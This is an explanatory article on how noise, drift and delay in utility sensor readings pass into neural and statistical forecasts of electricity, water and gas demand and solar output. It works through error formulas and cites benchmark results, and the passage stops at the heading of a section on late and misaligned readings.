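# How sensor noise, drift and delay affect learned forecasts in electricity, water and gas networks

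## How a utility forecast is made and where its readings go wrong

Electricity, water and gas utilities have to commit resources before they know how much their customers will use. Large power stations take hours to start and pumps take hours to fill a reservoir, so utilities plan from a forecast of demand for each hour of the coming day or week. Wind and solar plant operators forecast their output for similar reasons. Many of these forecasts now come from learned forecasters, which are models, usually neural networks, fitted to past data to predict future values of a measured quantity.

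The data come from field sensors, whose readings may contain random error (noise), become less accurate over months as the sensor's calibration slips (drift), or arrive late (delay). Without a second measurement for comparison, the forecaster treats a wrong reading the same as a right one, and the error affects both the forecast and its range of uncertainty.

### From the power line to the control room

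ISO New England (ISO-NE), which runs the high-voltage grid in six US states, publishes its rules for metering and forecasting, so its demand forecast is easy to follow from end to end.

An electricity forecast starts with measurements in substations and power plants. Ordinary instruments cannot be connected directly to a 345,000-volt line, so instrument transformers first scale the voltage and current down by a fixed ratio. A transducer turns those small signals into one proportional to the power on the line. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer on site, digitises the result and sends it to the control room's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Each step adds error, and *Modeling of SCADA and PMU Measurement Chains* (2023) models four sources: the instrument transformers, the cables behind them, the digital devices in the substation and the communication network.

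ISO-NE's *Metering and Telemetering Criteria* (2025) allows four seconds for readings of power flow on lines to neighbouring systems to get from the RTU to the operators' shared network. For most other analogue readings, it allows ten seconds after a change. That qualification matters because some RTUs transmit only when a value has moved by a set amount, which can differ between measuring points. *Balancing Authority Control*, a standard from NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, requires the data behind an operator's main balancing signal to be scanned at least every six seconds. It also requires that operators see a quality flag when those data are missing or invalid. The standard has no clause on forecasting models, so a flag on the operator's screen may not reach the database later used to train a model.

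Grid operators calculate a region's total demand because nobody meters it directly. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the hourly data that US grid operators report to the government, an operator adds up the metered generation in its area and subtracts the metered net flow to its neighbours. The demand figure therefore includes the errors of many meters. If 100 meters each have an independent random error of about 1 MW, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 10 MW, but if all 100 read 1 MW high, the total is off by 100 MW.

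The demand series then goes to the forecasting desk. ISO-NE's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023) describes the steps. The analyst on duty checks that the demand data have loaded, compares weather forecasts from several vendors, and picks the best available one based on each vendor's accuracy over the past seven days. Several models then run, including neural networks. Some of the networks are "fast" learners that give more weight to the last two days of demand and weather, while "regular" learners weight the recent past evenly. A separate program looks for past days with similar weather. The analyst weights and blends the results, adjusts them by hand where necessary, and posts an hourly forecast for the current day and the next six, first by 05:30 and again by 09:30. The forecast goes to the public website and to the control room's energy management system, where it is used in planning reserves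 and the market. If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to last, the analyst makes a new one.

### What goes into the model and what comes out

A forecaster's input history is the recent window of readings it receives. Its horizon is how far ahead it predicts, counted in time steps. The New York operator NYISO forecasts up to 168 hours ahead. A covariate is any input other than the quantity being forecast. Temperature is the usual covariate for electricity demand, along with humidity, wind and cloud. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), which compares forecasting models on 54 energy datasets, includes a diagram of a typical setup in which the model uses seven days of history to forecast one day, with weather forecasts and holiday markers as optional covariates.

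A covariate for a future hour, such as the weather, is itself a forecast and adds its own error. In June 2011, NYISO's day-ahead forecasts missed actual demand by 2.57% on average (NYISO, 2011). When NYISO reran them with the actual weather, the average error fell to 1.84%. More than a quarter of that month's error therefore came from the weather forecast, even though every demand meter was working as usual.

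Once the hour has passed, the measured demand becomes the outcome that the forecast was meant to predict, called the label in machine learning. Many utilities want a prediction interval as well as a single number. This is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it.

ISO-NE has been building prediction intervals for its seven-day load forecast, and Roberts (2026), in *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast*, reported about three months of daily results. Actual load fell below the 10th-percentile forecast 11.14% of the time and below the 90th-percentile forecast 90.84% of the time, so the interval between them contained 79.7% of outcomes, against a target of 80%.

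That is close, though it is an average over all hours, and the winter forecasts ran low. The prototype blends two methods. The first feeds plausible weather errors through the demand models. Its bands were too narrow whenever weather was not the main source of error, and they missed the actual load on many days when the forecast was decent. The second fits a normal distribution to the forecaster's past errors from the same season. Conformal calibration, which later sections cover, also uses past errors to set the width of the bands but assumes no particular distribution.

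The same terms apply to water and gas forecasts, but the data differ. Water utilities forecast from flow meters and tank levels. Many of their remote loggers run on batteries and upload only a few times a day, so their data tend to be older than a grid operator's. Water quality forecasts depend on chemical sensors, which need calibration far more often than transformers do. Gas demand follows temperature closely in the heating season, but the pipes store some gas, so the day's total matters more than demand in any single minute.

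Output forecasts for wind and solar plants depend mostly on the weather forecast. A plant's metered output can be misleading, because when the grid operator orders the plant to cut its output, the meter correctly records a number that has little to do with the weather. Rooftop solar is harder to forecast because much of it has no meter that the grid operator can read. Roberts describes a model that starts from the theoretical output of clean panels under a clear sky and reduces it according to the weather.

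### Noise, drift and delay

Write x(t) for the true value at time t and z(t) for the reading that the forecaster receives.

Sensor noise is random error that averages out over many readings:

z(t) = x(t) + e(t), where e(t) has an average of zero.

Cables pick up interference, and digital devices round the signal. *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited* (2025) gives each stage of the measurement chain, including the communication network, its own error term. Standards limit a device's total error more often than its random error. According to *Modeling of SCADA and PMU Measurement Chains*, no standard or study had thoroughly examined the random errors of instrument transformers, so anyone who simulates them has to assume their size. These errors must be small in the best equipment, since *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data*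 (2025) puts the maximum magnitude error at 0.15% for revenue-quality measurements, the grade utilities use for billing.

Chemical sensors are much less accurate. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, tested dissolved-oxygen sensors, which water and wastewater plants rely on, against a reference instrument. In their worked example, after correction for drift, half the remaining errors were under 1 point on a 0–100 scale and 90% were under 10. These errors have a much longer tail than the normally distributed noise that simulations usually add.

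Measurement drift is a systematic error that changes slowly:

z(t) = (1 + g(t)) x(t) + b(t).

Here g(t) is an error of scale and b(t) is an offset. A voltage transformer whose ratio has drifted by half a percent has g = 0.005, and a pressure gauge that shows 2 metres of water in an empty pipe has b = 2. Chemists call these sensitivity and baseline. *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data* attributes instrument transformers' loss of accuracy to ageing and environmental conditions. *Coupling Capacitor Voltage Transformers (CCVTs)*, published by the test-equipment maker Megger, describes one mechanism in a common high-voltage type, where elements of the capacitor stack fail one by one and each failure lowers the ratio and adds to the phase error. Dissolved-oxygen sensors drift because their surfaces foul, contaminants poison them and their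 membranes wear.

New voltage transformers for metering must meet accuracy classes from 0.15% to 1.2%. The limits in service are wider. ISO-NE allows an error of 10 MW or 4.5% of the device's full-scale value, whichever is smaller, and an owner who chooses periodic testing over monthly comparison may go six years between transducer calibrations. The monthly comparison is a practical test for drift, which routinely causes six consecutive errors in the same direction, while noise seldom does. The owner checks 24 hourly samples against other meters or calculated values. A single sample outside the tolerance may be acceptable, but after six in a row the owner must recalibrate, repair or replace the device.

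Delay means that the forecaster receives an old value as though it were current:

z(t) = x(t − d).

The lag d may be constant or vary from reading to reading. An RTU that transmits only when a value changes produces a small, variable lag in normal operation. If its link fails, the last value can stay in the database and look like a steady flow. Clocks also add timing errors. Phasor measurement units, which time-stamp voltages and currents by GPS, lose accuracy when their oscillators drift or the satellite signal drops out. ISO-NE allows the recorders behind its billing data to run up to 15 seconds off standard time.

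A delay of seconds hardly affects an hourly forecast. Longer delays arise later, when readings become reported data. Under the 2016 version of its rules, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) wanted each hour's demand within ten minutes of the end of the hour if possible, and otherwise within the next hour. Net generation followed the next morning, and flows to individual neighbours after two days. The reporting lag is the time from a measurement until the forecaster can use it. When two channels have different lags, their readings become misaligned, so this hour's temperature may be paired with last hour's demand.

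### A faulty sensor or a changed world

If demand readings have run 3% higher since March, the cause may be a scale error (g = 0.03) or a real 3% rise in demand. Both produce the same z(t), so no analysis of that series alone can tell them apart.

Concept drift is a real change in the process being forecast. For example, ISO-NE (2026) reports that data centres and other large loads are rapidly increasing electricity demand outside New England. New England has seen no similar growth so far and ISO-NE expects little there in the coming decade, but its forecasters have built a framework for such loads. Rooftop solar is a less obvious case. Reported demand, as the EIA notes, leaves out whatever small local generators supply directly, so accurate meters record lower midday demand on the grid after a household installs panels, even if it uses as much electricity as before.

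After concept drift, the forecaster should learn the new pattern as quickly as it can, but after sensor drift someone should correct the sensor, because a forecaster that learns the new pattern has learned the fault. Routine refitting fits the model to both kinds of drift. NYISO re-estimates its day-ahead models before June each year, and whatever is in the record by then, growth or miscalibration, goes into the model. The two can be told apart only with outside evidence, such as a billing meter on the same line, a physical balance across the network, or a technician's check with a reference instrument.

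Hurst and colleagues use "environmental drift" for a humidity sensor whose output changes with temperature while the humidity stays the same. Despite the name, this is a fault in the reading, so it belongs with sensor drift.

### Faulty inputs and faulty outcomes

A utility uses the demand reading for 3 p.m. today in two ways. Today it scores yesterday's forecast against the reading, and perhaps uses the reading to set the width of its next prediction interval. Tomorrow the reading becomes part of the input history for new forecasts. An error in the reading doesn't change the forecast already made for today, but it distorts the utility's measure of how accurate its forecasts are. It also distorts later forecasts that use the reading as input.

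Training and scoring a forecaster on the same readings can hide sensor drift completely. If a fault makes recorded demand 50 MW too high month after month, a forecaster trained on that record learns to predict demand plus 50 MW. The utility finds no bias when it scores the forecasts against the same record, but it buys 50 MW too much every hour. Noise in the recorded outcomes instead makes a forecaster look worse than it is, because even a perfect forecast of demand would differ from a noisy reading.

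Errors in demand records are common. Catalyst Cooperative's *out_eia930__hourly_operations*, a cleaned version of the US hourly electricity data, fills in missing demand values and replaces anomalous ones. ISO-NE's analysts consult a seven-day accuracy report when deciding how much weight to give each model, so a week of bad demand readings can lead them to favor the model that matched those readings most closely.

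Laboratory experiments often avoid this difficulty because the researcher adds the faults and keeps a clean copy of the outcomes. Researchers usually measure degradation, the error on corrupted inputs divided by the error on clean ones, where 1 means no loss. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) scores each forecaster by its highest degradation in any fault scenario, because a low average can hide one severe failure. A utility with a drifting meter has no clean copy, so it cannot compute the ratio.

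### What a wrong forecast costs

When Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned electric and water utility, overestimates demand, it spends money on fuel and operations it does not need, and when it underestimates, it has to buy power on the spot market, often at high prices. In September 2026 its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that one degree of temperature error on the coldest winter day can cost up to $100,000 an hour (Google Cloud, 2026). She put the effect of one degree at roughly 100 MW in Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $1,000 for each megawatt-hour of shortfall at the worst moments.

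When a shortfall costs more than a surplus, as it does here, the utility should plan for more than the middle forecast. Suppose each missing megawatt-hour costs u and each surplus one costs s. Planning for one more megawatt-hour saves u if demand exceeds the plan and wastes s if it does not, so the utility should add capacity until the probability that demand stays within the plan reaches u / (u + s). With u = $1,000 and, for illustration, s = $50, that is about 95%. The spare capacity between the middle forecast and the 95% level is a form of reserve, and the prediction interval determines its size.

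A drifting meter shifts that plan, and the effect depends on the direction of the drift. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 MW, and drift moves the whole forecast by 150 MW. If the meter reads low, the chance of a shortfall in any hour rises from 5% to about 13%, and the expected cost rises by about $5,700 an hour. If it reads high by the same amount, shortfalls become rarer and the expected cost rises by about $2,700 an hour. Measures such as mean squared error are the same for both drifts.

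### Utilities that already rely on such forecasts

Grid operators used neural networks well before the current wave of AI. PJM is the largest US grid operator, and its article *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, an older piece with an example from 2016, lists eight demand models that dispatchers choose among. Many of them are neural networks.

Newer systems need less local training. In the comparison by Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2, a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of time series, had a median normalised error of 0.472 on energy data it had never seen. XGBoost, a tree-based method trained on each dataset's full history, had an error of 0.611. Google Cloud's *Charging up* reports that NextEra, the owner of Florida Power & Light, is deploying TimesFM 2.5, another pretrained model of this kind. NextEra also runs a dispatch and outage-scheduling tool on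 roughly half a trillion data points a day of telemetry, load data and generation profiles, and says the tool saved customers more than $20 million in 2026 up to early September.

Santee Cooper and Google are building a version of WeatherNext 2, Google's learned weather model, that accounts for two lakes large enough to create their own microclimate. WeatherNext 2 generates hundreds of scenarios for up to 15 days ahead in under a minute. The utility previously relied on traditional meteorological models, Utility Dive reports, and it intends to keep accountability and risk management with human operators. It aims to save up to $3 million a year on spot-market purchases, according to Google Cloud. A better weather model improves the future covariates in a demand forecast, but it does not correct errors in the meter readings used alongside them.

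On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every AI system they use and their policies for governing those systems. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission's concerns include misconfiguration errors and "functional brittleness".

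## How noise and drift in the readings pass into the forecast

A forecaster applies the same arithmetic to an error in a reading as to the reading itself. For a linear forecaster, this arithmetic is short enough to write out in full, and it explains much of what experiments on neural networks have found.

### A linear forecaster

Take a forecaster that multiplies each of the last n readings by a fixed weight and adds a constant c:

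forecast = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Suppose each reading is the true value plus its own random error e, plus an offset b that all n readings share. Then

forecast = forecast from the true values + (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ) + b(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The random errors average zero, so the middle term scatters the forecast without moving its average. If the errors are independent of one another and have variance s², the variance of that term is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Provided the noise is also unrelated to the error the forecaster would have made on clean readings, the squared errors add:

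mean squared error = clean mean squared error + s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The offset moves every forecast in the same direction, by b times the plain sum of the weights.

Suppose two forecasters predict demand a few minutes ahead, each with a root-mean-square error of 30 MW on clean readings, and the sensor noise is 20 MW. The first repeats the last reading, which gives it a single weight of 1, so its mean squared error is 30² + 20² = 1,300 and its root-mean-square error is about 36 MW. The second averages 24 readings from the past hour, so it has 24 weights of 1/24, whose squares sum to 1/24. Noise adds only 400/24, or about 17, to its mean squared error, and its root-mean-square error stays at about 30 MW.

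With a 20 MW offset in place of the noise, both forecasts move by the full 20 MW because each set of weights sums to 1. Averaging therefore does not reduce drift as it does noise, and both errors are about 36 MW.

The table adds two more forecasters and gives all four the same clean error, to isolate the effect of the weights. In practice an hourly average lags when demand rises steeply in the morning, so its clean error would be larger.

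| Forecaster | Sum of squared weights | Sum of weights | Error with 20 MW noise | Error with 20 MW offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 1 | 1 | 36 MW | 36 MW |
| Average of 24 readings | 0.042 | 1 | 30 MW | 36 MW |
| Straight line through the last two readings | 5 | 1 | 54 MW | 36 MW |
| 0.8 × average of 24 readings, plus a constant | 0.027 | 0.8 | 30 MW | 34 MW |

The straight-line forecast is twice the last reading minus the one before, so it is the most sensitive to noise. It is no more sensitive to an offset than the other forecasts, except the one whose weights on the readings sum to less than 1. That forecast reduces the offset because it relies partly on a constant that meter errors don't affect.

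Forecasting models also give weights to weather inputs, in megawatts per degree of temperature or per metre per second of wind speed. At Santee Cooper, one degree changes demand by roughly 100 MW on the coldest day, so a thermometer that reads half a degree high shifts that day's forecast by about 50 MW. The same error has a larger effect in larger systems. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) reports that a 1 °C error corresponds to hundreds of megawatts on Hydro-Québec's network.

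An offset in a covariate harms the forecasts only if it has changed since training. If a thermometer has read one degree high for the whole record, fitting the model adjusts the constant c to compensate, and the forecasts are as good as they would be without the offset. They become worse when a technician replaces the thermometer with a correct one. An offset in the demand meter is different because the model learns to reproduce it.

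A scale error g shifts the forecast by g times the weighted sum of the true values, so its effect grows with demand. If demand readings are half a percent too high, and the model's weights sum to 1 with no constant term, the forecast is 50 MW too high when demand is 10,000 MW and 100 MW too high when it is 20,000 MW.

### Errors that last for hours

Many sensor errors fall between noise and drift. They are random over a month but keep the same sign for several hours, so averaging over those hours removes only part of them.

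Fay and Ringwood (2010), in *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, compared temperature forecasts for Dublin airport with the readings and found that the forecasts stayed too high or too low for long stretches. Irish weather arrives in fronts, and a forecast that misjudges a front stays wrong until the next one. They therefore rejected the independent random noise that earlier load-forecasting studies had used to model these errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) uses a simpler description, a first-order autoregressive process, in which each hour's error is a fraction φ of the previous hour's error plus a new random part.

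Suppose the 20 MW errors in the worked example have a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next. Averaging 24 of them leaves an error of about 14 MW, compared with about 4 MW if they were independent. The forecast error is then about 33 MW, halfway between the results for pure noise and a pure offset. An experiment that adds independent noise to each hour therefore tends to make any forecaster that smooths its inputs look more accurate than it would be with correlated errors.

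### Curved responses

A neural network has no fixed weights. For small errors, though, its slopes at the current input (how much the output moves per unit of each reading) play the same part, and the formulas above hold approximately with slopes in place of weights. Curvature adds an effect that linear forecasters do not have. If f is the forecaster's response to an input x with a random error e, then

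f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)e + ½f″(x)e²

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term and leaves a bias of ½f″(x)s², half the second derivative times the noise variance. Zero-mean noise in the input therefore produces an error in the output that does not average out.

Noise in temperature readings can make electricity demand forecasts too high on average, because people use more power both when it is cold and when it is hot. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, 2025) describes the average relationship between load and temperature as a V, with a turning point that varies by hour of day. If demand rises by 5 MW times the square of the distance from 18 °C, the second derivative is 10, and zero-mean temperature noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C makes the forecast 20 MW too high on average, whatever the temperature.

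On a 30 °C afternoon, that 20 MW bias is much smaller than the scatter, because the slope there is 120 MW per degree and the noise moves individual hourly forecasts by about 240 MW. Over a full day, the scatter partly cancels if the errors are independent, but a 20 MW bias in every hour makes the forecast 480 MWh too high.

The formula fails at the bottom of a sharp V, which has no second derivative, but the average forecast can be calculated directly. With a slope of 100 MW per degree on each side and normally distributed noise of 2 °C, the forecast is on average about 160 MW too high when the true temperature is at the turning point, because an error in either direction looks like heating or cooling weather. Four degrees away, the bias is only about 3 MW. The bias is therefore largest on mild days, when the grid is under little strain, while the scatter is greatest where the curve is steepest,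 on the days when a shortfall costs most.

### Training on noisy readings

So far the weights have been those of a forecaster fitted to clean data. A forecaster fitted to noisy data ends up with different ones. Take one input, temperature, with a standard deviation of 5 °C and a true effect of β = 100 MW per degree. If the readings in the training record have noise of variance s², the slope that minimises the squared error is

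β × 25 / (25 + s²)

With 2 °C noise, that comes to 86 MW per degree. A high reading is partly high temperature and partly noise, so the best forecast responds less to it than to an exact reading. Statisticians call this attenuation. The next table gives the resulting error, in megawatts, in the temperature part of the forecast.

| Fitted slope | No noise in use | 2 °C noise in use | 4 °C noise in use |
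|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (trained on clean data) | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 86 (trained with 2 °C noise) | 69 | 186 | 352 |
| 61 (trained with 4 °C noise) | 195 | 230 | 312 |

Each slope is the best of the three at the noise level it was fitted to. Shrinking the slope helps only while that level stays the same, so a utility that installs better thermometers or buys a better weather forecast has to refit the model to get the full benefit. If the noise falls from 4 °C to 2 °C, the error of the last forecaster in the table falls from 312 MW to 230 MW without refitting, and to 186 MW with it.

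The same happens in neural networks. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network trained on inputs with a little random noise and expanded its output in powers of the noise, as above. The expected training error is the ordinary error plus the noise variance times the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to each input. The second multiplies the network's error by the curvature of its output, and Bishop showed that it vanishes, to the order of the approximation, once the network fits the average outcome for each input. This leaves a penalty on steep slopes. In a linear forecaster the slopes are the weights, and the penalty is the s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) of the error formula.

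Training on noisy readings penalizes squared weights, which does little against drift. When 24 recent readings are nearly equal, the penalty for a total weight of 1 is smallest if each reading gets a weight of 1/24. If demand varies by 500 MW and the noise is 20 MW, the best total weight for those readings is still above 0.999. The forecaster therefore learns to average the readings, and an offset they share passes into the forecast almost unchanged.

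Load forecasters can train their models on observed weather or on weather forecasts. Archives of weather forecasts are often short, and the forecasts keep improving, so a model trained on old ones has slopes suited to errors that no longer occur. Fay and Ringwood trained four small neural networks on measured Irish weather and demand. One used temperature, one used wind and cloud, one used only past demand, and one used all of these. They then set the weights for combining the four based on the errors each made under simulated weather-forecast errors.

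With measured weather as input, the temperature network and the network that used all the inputs were the best single networks. When the weather inputs contained simulated forecast errors, the network that ignored weather was the best of the four, with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE, the average error as a share of demand) of 2.27%. Combining the networks lowered the MAPE to 2.15%. The same networks did significantly worse when the combination weights were set on measured weather.

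### Normalising each window by its own mean

Many recent forecasters subtract each input window's mean, divide by its standard deviation, run the network on the result, and then reverse the first two steps on the output. Machine-learning researchers call this instance normalisation, and RevIN is a common version with two extra learned parameters.

If every reading in the window is offset by b, the mean rises by b and the standard deviation does not change, so the network receives the same normalised input and returns the same output. The last step then adds back a mean that is b too high, which shifts the forecast by exactly b, whatever the network has learned. A scale error that multiplies every reading by 1 + g also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by 1 + g. The network's input is again unchanged, and the forecast is multiplied by 1 + g.

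Toner and Darlow (2024) proved in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that a linear layer combined with instance normalisation can represent exactly those linear forecasters whose weights sum to 1 for every step of the horizon and whose added constant scales with the window's standard deviation. Subtracting the last reading, as the NLinear model does, also forces the weights to sum to 1. Training can still spread the weights to suppress noise, but it cannot lower their total to suppress an offset.

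Designers accept this because a real change in level looks the same as a sensor fault. If demand has grown by 20 MW, a normalised forecaster adjusts to the new level at once, while the forecast from one with a total weight of 0.8 and a fixed constant is at first 4 MW too low. Normalisation in effect treats every change of level as concept drift, which makes the forecast less accurate when the change is a sensor fault. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, faults degraded forecasters more on every dataset when they used RevIN. A later section covers these results.

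Drift in a weather station can also bias a load forecast. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, normalised future temperatures by the mean and spread of the past window, so that no future information could leak in. This cancels any offset shared by past and future temperatures. But a utility often takes past temperatures from its own station and future ones from a weather service. If the station has drifted one degree high, tomorrow looks one degree colder relative to the past week than it will be. On a summer afternoon when each extra degree adds 100 MW of load, the load forecast would be about 100 MW too low even if the weather forecast was correct.

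### Load forecasts with noisy future weather

Li (2022) points out in *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting* that most academic work on load forecasting tests models with the weather that actually occurred, which avoids the problem of errors in weather forecasts. The 2026 benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues is a useful exception, measuring day-ahead load forecasts with no future covariates, with perfect ones, and with covariates at three levels of noise.

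It uses three hourly datasets, each covering five years, with about three and a half years for training, six months for validation and one year for testing. The ISO New England data cover 2015–2019, with temperature, dew point and the operator's day-ahead demand estimate as covariates. The data from an anonymous North American utility cover 1987–1991, with temperature as the only covariate. The California data cover 2021–2025 and include temperatures in five regions and the output of solar and wind plants.

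Three of the eight forecasters in the benchmark can use future covariates. Informer and TimesNet are networks trained from scratch on each dataset. Informer uses attention, which weighs every part of the input against every other, while TimesNet finds the strongest repeating cycles in the data and models variation within and between them. The benchmark tests the pretrained Chronos-2 both as released (zero-shot) and after further training on the load data (fine-tuned).

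To set the size of the noise, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model to each covariate and measured the standard deviation of the model's errors on the validation data. At prediction time, they added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation λ times as large to the future values of every covariate except the New England demand estimate, which is already a forecast. The table gives mean absolute errors in megawatts.

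| Data | Forecaster | No future covariates | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 |
| | Chronos-2, zero-shot | 497 | 266 | 303 | 380 | 1,208 |
| | TimesNet | 567 | 264 | 273 | 301 | 707 |
| | Informer | 616 | 318 | 350 | 431 | 1,230 |
| North American utility | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 63 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 131 |
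| | Chronos-2, zero-shot | 66 | 53 | 56 | 60 | 125 |
| | TimesNet | 73 | 51 | 53 | 57 | 122 |
| | Informer | 83 | 62 | 65 | 74 | 137 |
| California | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| | Chronos-2, zero-shot | 604 | 550 | 618 | 733 | 1,267 |
| | TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |
| | Informer | 897 | 669 | 704 | 792 | 1,703 |

With perfect covariates, fine-tuned Chronos-2 is the best forecaster on all three datasets, and its error on the New England data is half what it is without them. At λ = 1, TimesNet is more accurate than fine-tuned Chronos-2 on all three. At λ = 5, fine-tuned Chronos-2 has an average error of 986 MW on New England demand, more than twice its error with no future covariates.

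California reaches that point at a lower noise level. At λ = 1, fine-tuned Chronos-2 has an error of 590 MW, against 567 MW without future covariates. Even TimesNet, at 572 MW, does not beat the 567 MW. The pretrained model Moirai 2.0 uses only past load, so noise in the weather data does not affect it. Its error is 646 MW in California and 504 MW in New England, and at λ = 5 it beats every forecaster that uses covariates on all three datasets.

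A forecaster whose weights account for the noise in its covariates would do no worse than one without covariates. In the single-temperature example, ignoring temperature gives an error of 500 MW. With 10 °C noise, the slope trained on clean data gives 1,000 MW, but a slope shrunk to suit that noise gives 447 MW, slightly better than ignoring temperature. The benchmark added noise only at prediction time, so its models still weighted the covariates as if they were clean. Much of the loss at λ = 5 probably comes from that mismatch, and training at a realistic noise level should recover some of it.

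The rule that squared errors add strictly applies to root-mean-square errors, but it fits these results loosely. Extrapolated from the rise between λ = 0 and λ = 1, it gives a New England error at λ = 5 of about 770 MW for TimesNet, against a measured 707 MW, and about 1,260 MW for fine-tuned Chronos-2, against a measured 986 MW. Both models respond less than proportionally to very large input errors. By the same rule, fine-tuned Chronos-2 would start to do better without future covariates in New England at a λ between 1.6 and 2.1.

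Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet copes better because random perturbations disturb dominant cycles less than they disturb individual hours, though they did not test that explanation. If it is right, the advantage may depend on the noise being independent. A temperature forecast that is two degrees too warm all day raises the level of the daily cycle without changing its shape, and identifying cycles does not remove that error. Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge that real forecast errors persist over time, can be biased and need not follow a normal distribution. λ is also scaled to a statistical model's errors, so λ = 1 does not correspond to the errors of any particular weather service or to a fixed number of degrees.

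### Tests with real weather forecasts and with temperature noise

Errors in real weather forecasts raised the load error less in a test on heat demand in Munich. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) predicted the load on a district heating network 24 hours ahead for 208 days between June and December 2024. They did this once with measured temperatures for the coming day and once with retrospective forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. With the weather forecasts, the root-mean-square error of Chronos-2 rose from 11.41% to 12.56% of average load, a factor of 1.10. The error of TabPFN-TS, a model pretrained entirely on synthetic tables, rose from 11.89% to 12.77%, a factor of 1.07.

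Those increases are smaller than the one in NYISO's 2011 rerun, where forecast weather raised the error by about 40%, but the two tests differ in season, error measure, and age of the weather forecasts. The Munich models also had the advantage of receiving measured and forecast temperatures side by side for the preceding 12 weeks, from which they could infer how accurate the forecasts were. That setup had the lowest point errors of the forecast-weather configurations tried.

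Noise in the temperature readings barely affected load forecasts in a California test. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, trained PowerMamba, a compact network that reads a long sequence step by step while updating an internal summary, on load and weather from November 2023 to November 2025. They then added normally distributed noise to the air temperature input. The MAPE for 24-hour forecasts was 3.68% with clean temperatures, 3.68% with 1 °C noise, 3.69% with 2 °C and 3.72% with 3 °C. Retraining the network from different random starting points changed its MAPE by about 0.09 points, more than twice the effect of the largest noise.

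Weather clearly matters to this network, whose error without any weather inputs was 7.31%. But the test corrupted only air temperature, one of eight weather inputs. Dew point and relative humidity stayed clean, and together they determine air temperature, so the network still had the correct value indirectly. Hong and Lee also describe the network's encoder as receiving only the 240 hours before the forecast, so the noise seems to have affected ten days of past temperatures, where averaging works well, and not a single forecast for tomorrow. The test does not cover any other forecaster, or show how PowerMamba would respond when a weather service gets a warm front wrong and makes errors in temperature, humidity and cloud together.

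### Irradiance errors at a solar plant

Solar output is almost proportional to irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on the panels. In *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) studied a 50 MW plant in Vietnam where the correlation between output and irradiance was 0.987. They trained three forecasters on a year of clean five-minute data, then corrupted the irradiance readings in the test data. The Transformer, an attention-based network, and the LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, received the previous 24 hours of weather and power readings. LightGBM, which is built from decision trees, received only the weather readings for the current time step.

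A random number between zero and a ceiling was added to each reading, with the ceiling ranging from 5% to 50% of the highest irradiance on record. The table shows root-mean-square errors as a percentage of plant capacity for three days in the dry season and three in the monsoon.

| Forecaster | March, clean | March, 50% noise | June, clean | June, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.45 | 3.01 | 5.61 | 6.31 |
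| LSTM | 2.47 | 3.77 | 5.95 | 6.55 |
| LightGBM | 3.90 | 15.34 | 7.07 | 19.35 |

The added numbers are never negative, so they bias the readings upward as well as adding noise. A number drawn evenly between 0 and A has a mean of A/2 and a variance of A²/12. Its mean square is A²/3, and the bias accounts for three-quarters of that. At the 50% setting, the readings are too high by an average of a quarter of full-scale irradiance, day and night, and the random part has a standard deviation of about 14% of full scale. Even perfect averaging of the inputs would remove only the random part.

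The Transformer and the LSTM could also rely heavily on past power readings, which stayed clean. With five-minute data, a plant's recent output is a strong guide to the next value. Nguyen and Pham deliberately left these readings out of LightGBM's input to measure what a network's built-in memory contributes, and they kept the power readings clean so that errors would not feed back through the forecast. These choices make it hard to attribute the whole difference to the attention mechanism, as they do. LightGBM might have lost far less accuracy if given the last few power readings, and the Transformer might have lost more with a faulty power meter.

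The study used only six test days, and its errors only raise the readings. This is a reasonable way to imitate an attacker inflating the readings, one of the study's two scenarios. It is less suited to the other, calibration drift, because the most common cause of drift in an outdoor irradiance sensor is dust on its glass, which makes it read low.

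## Late, stale and misaligned readings

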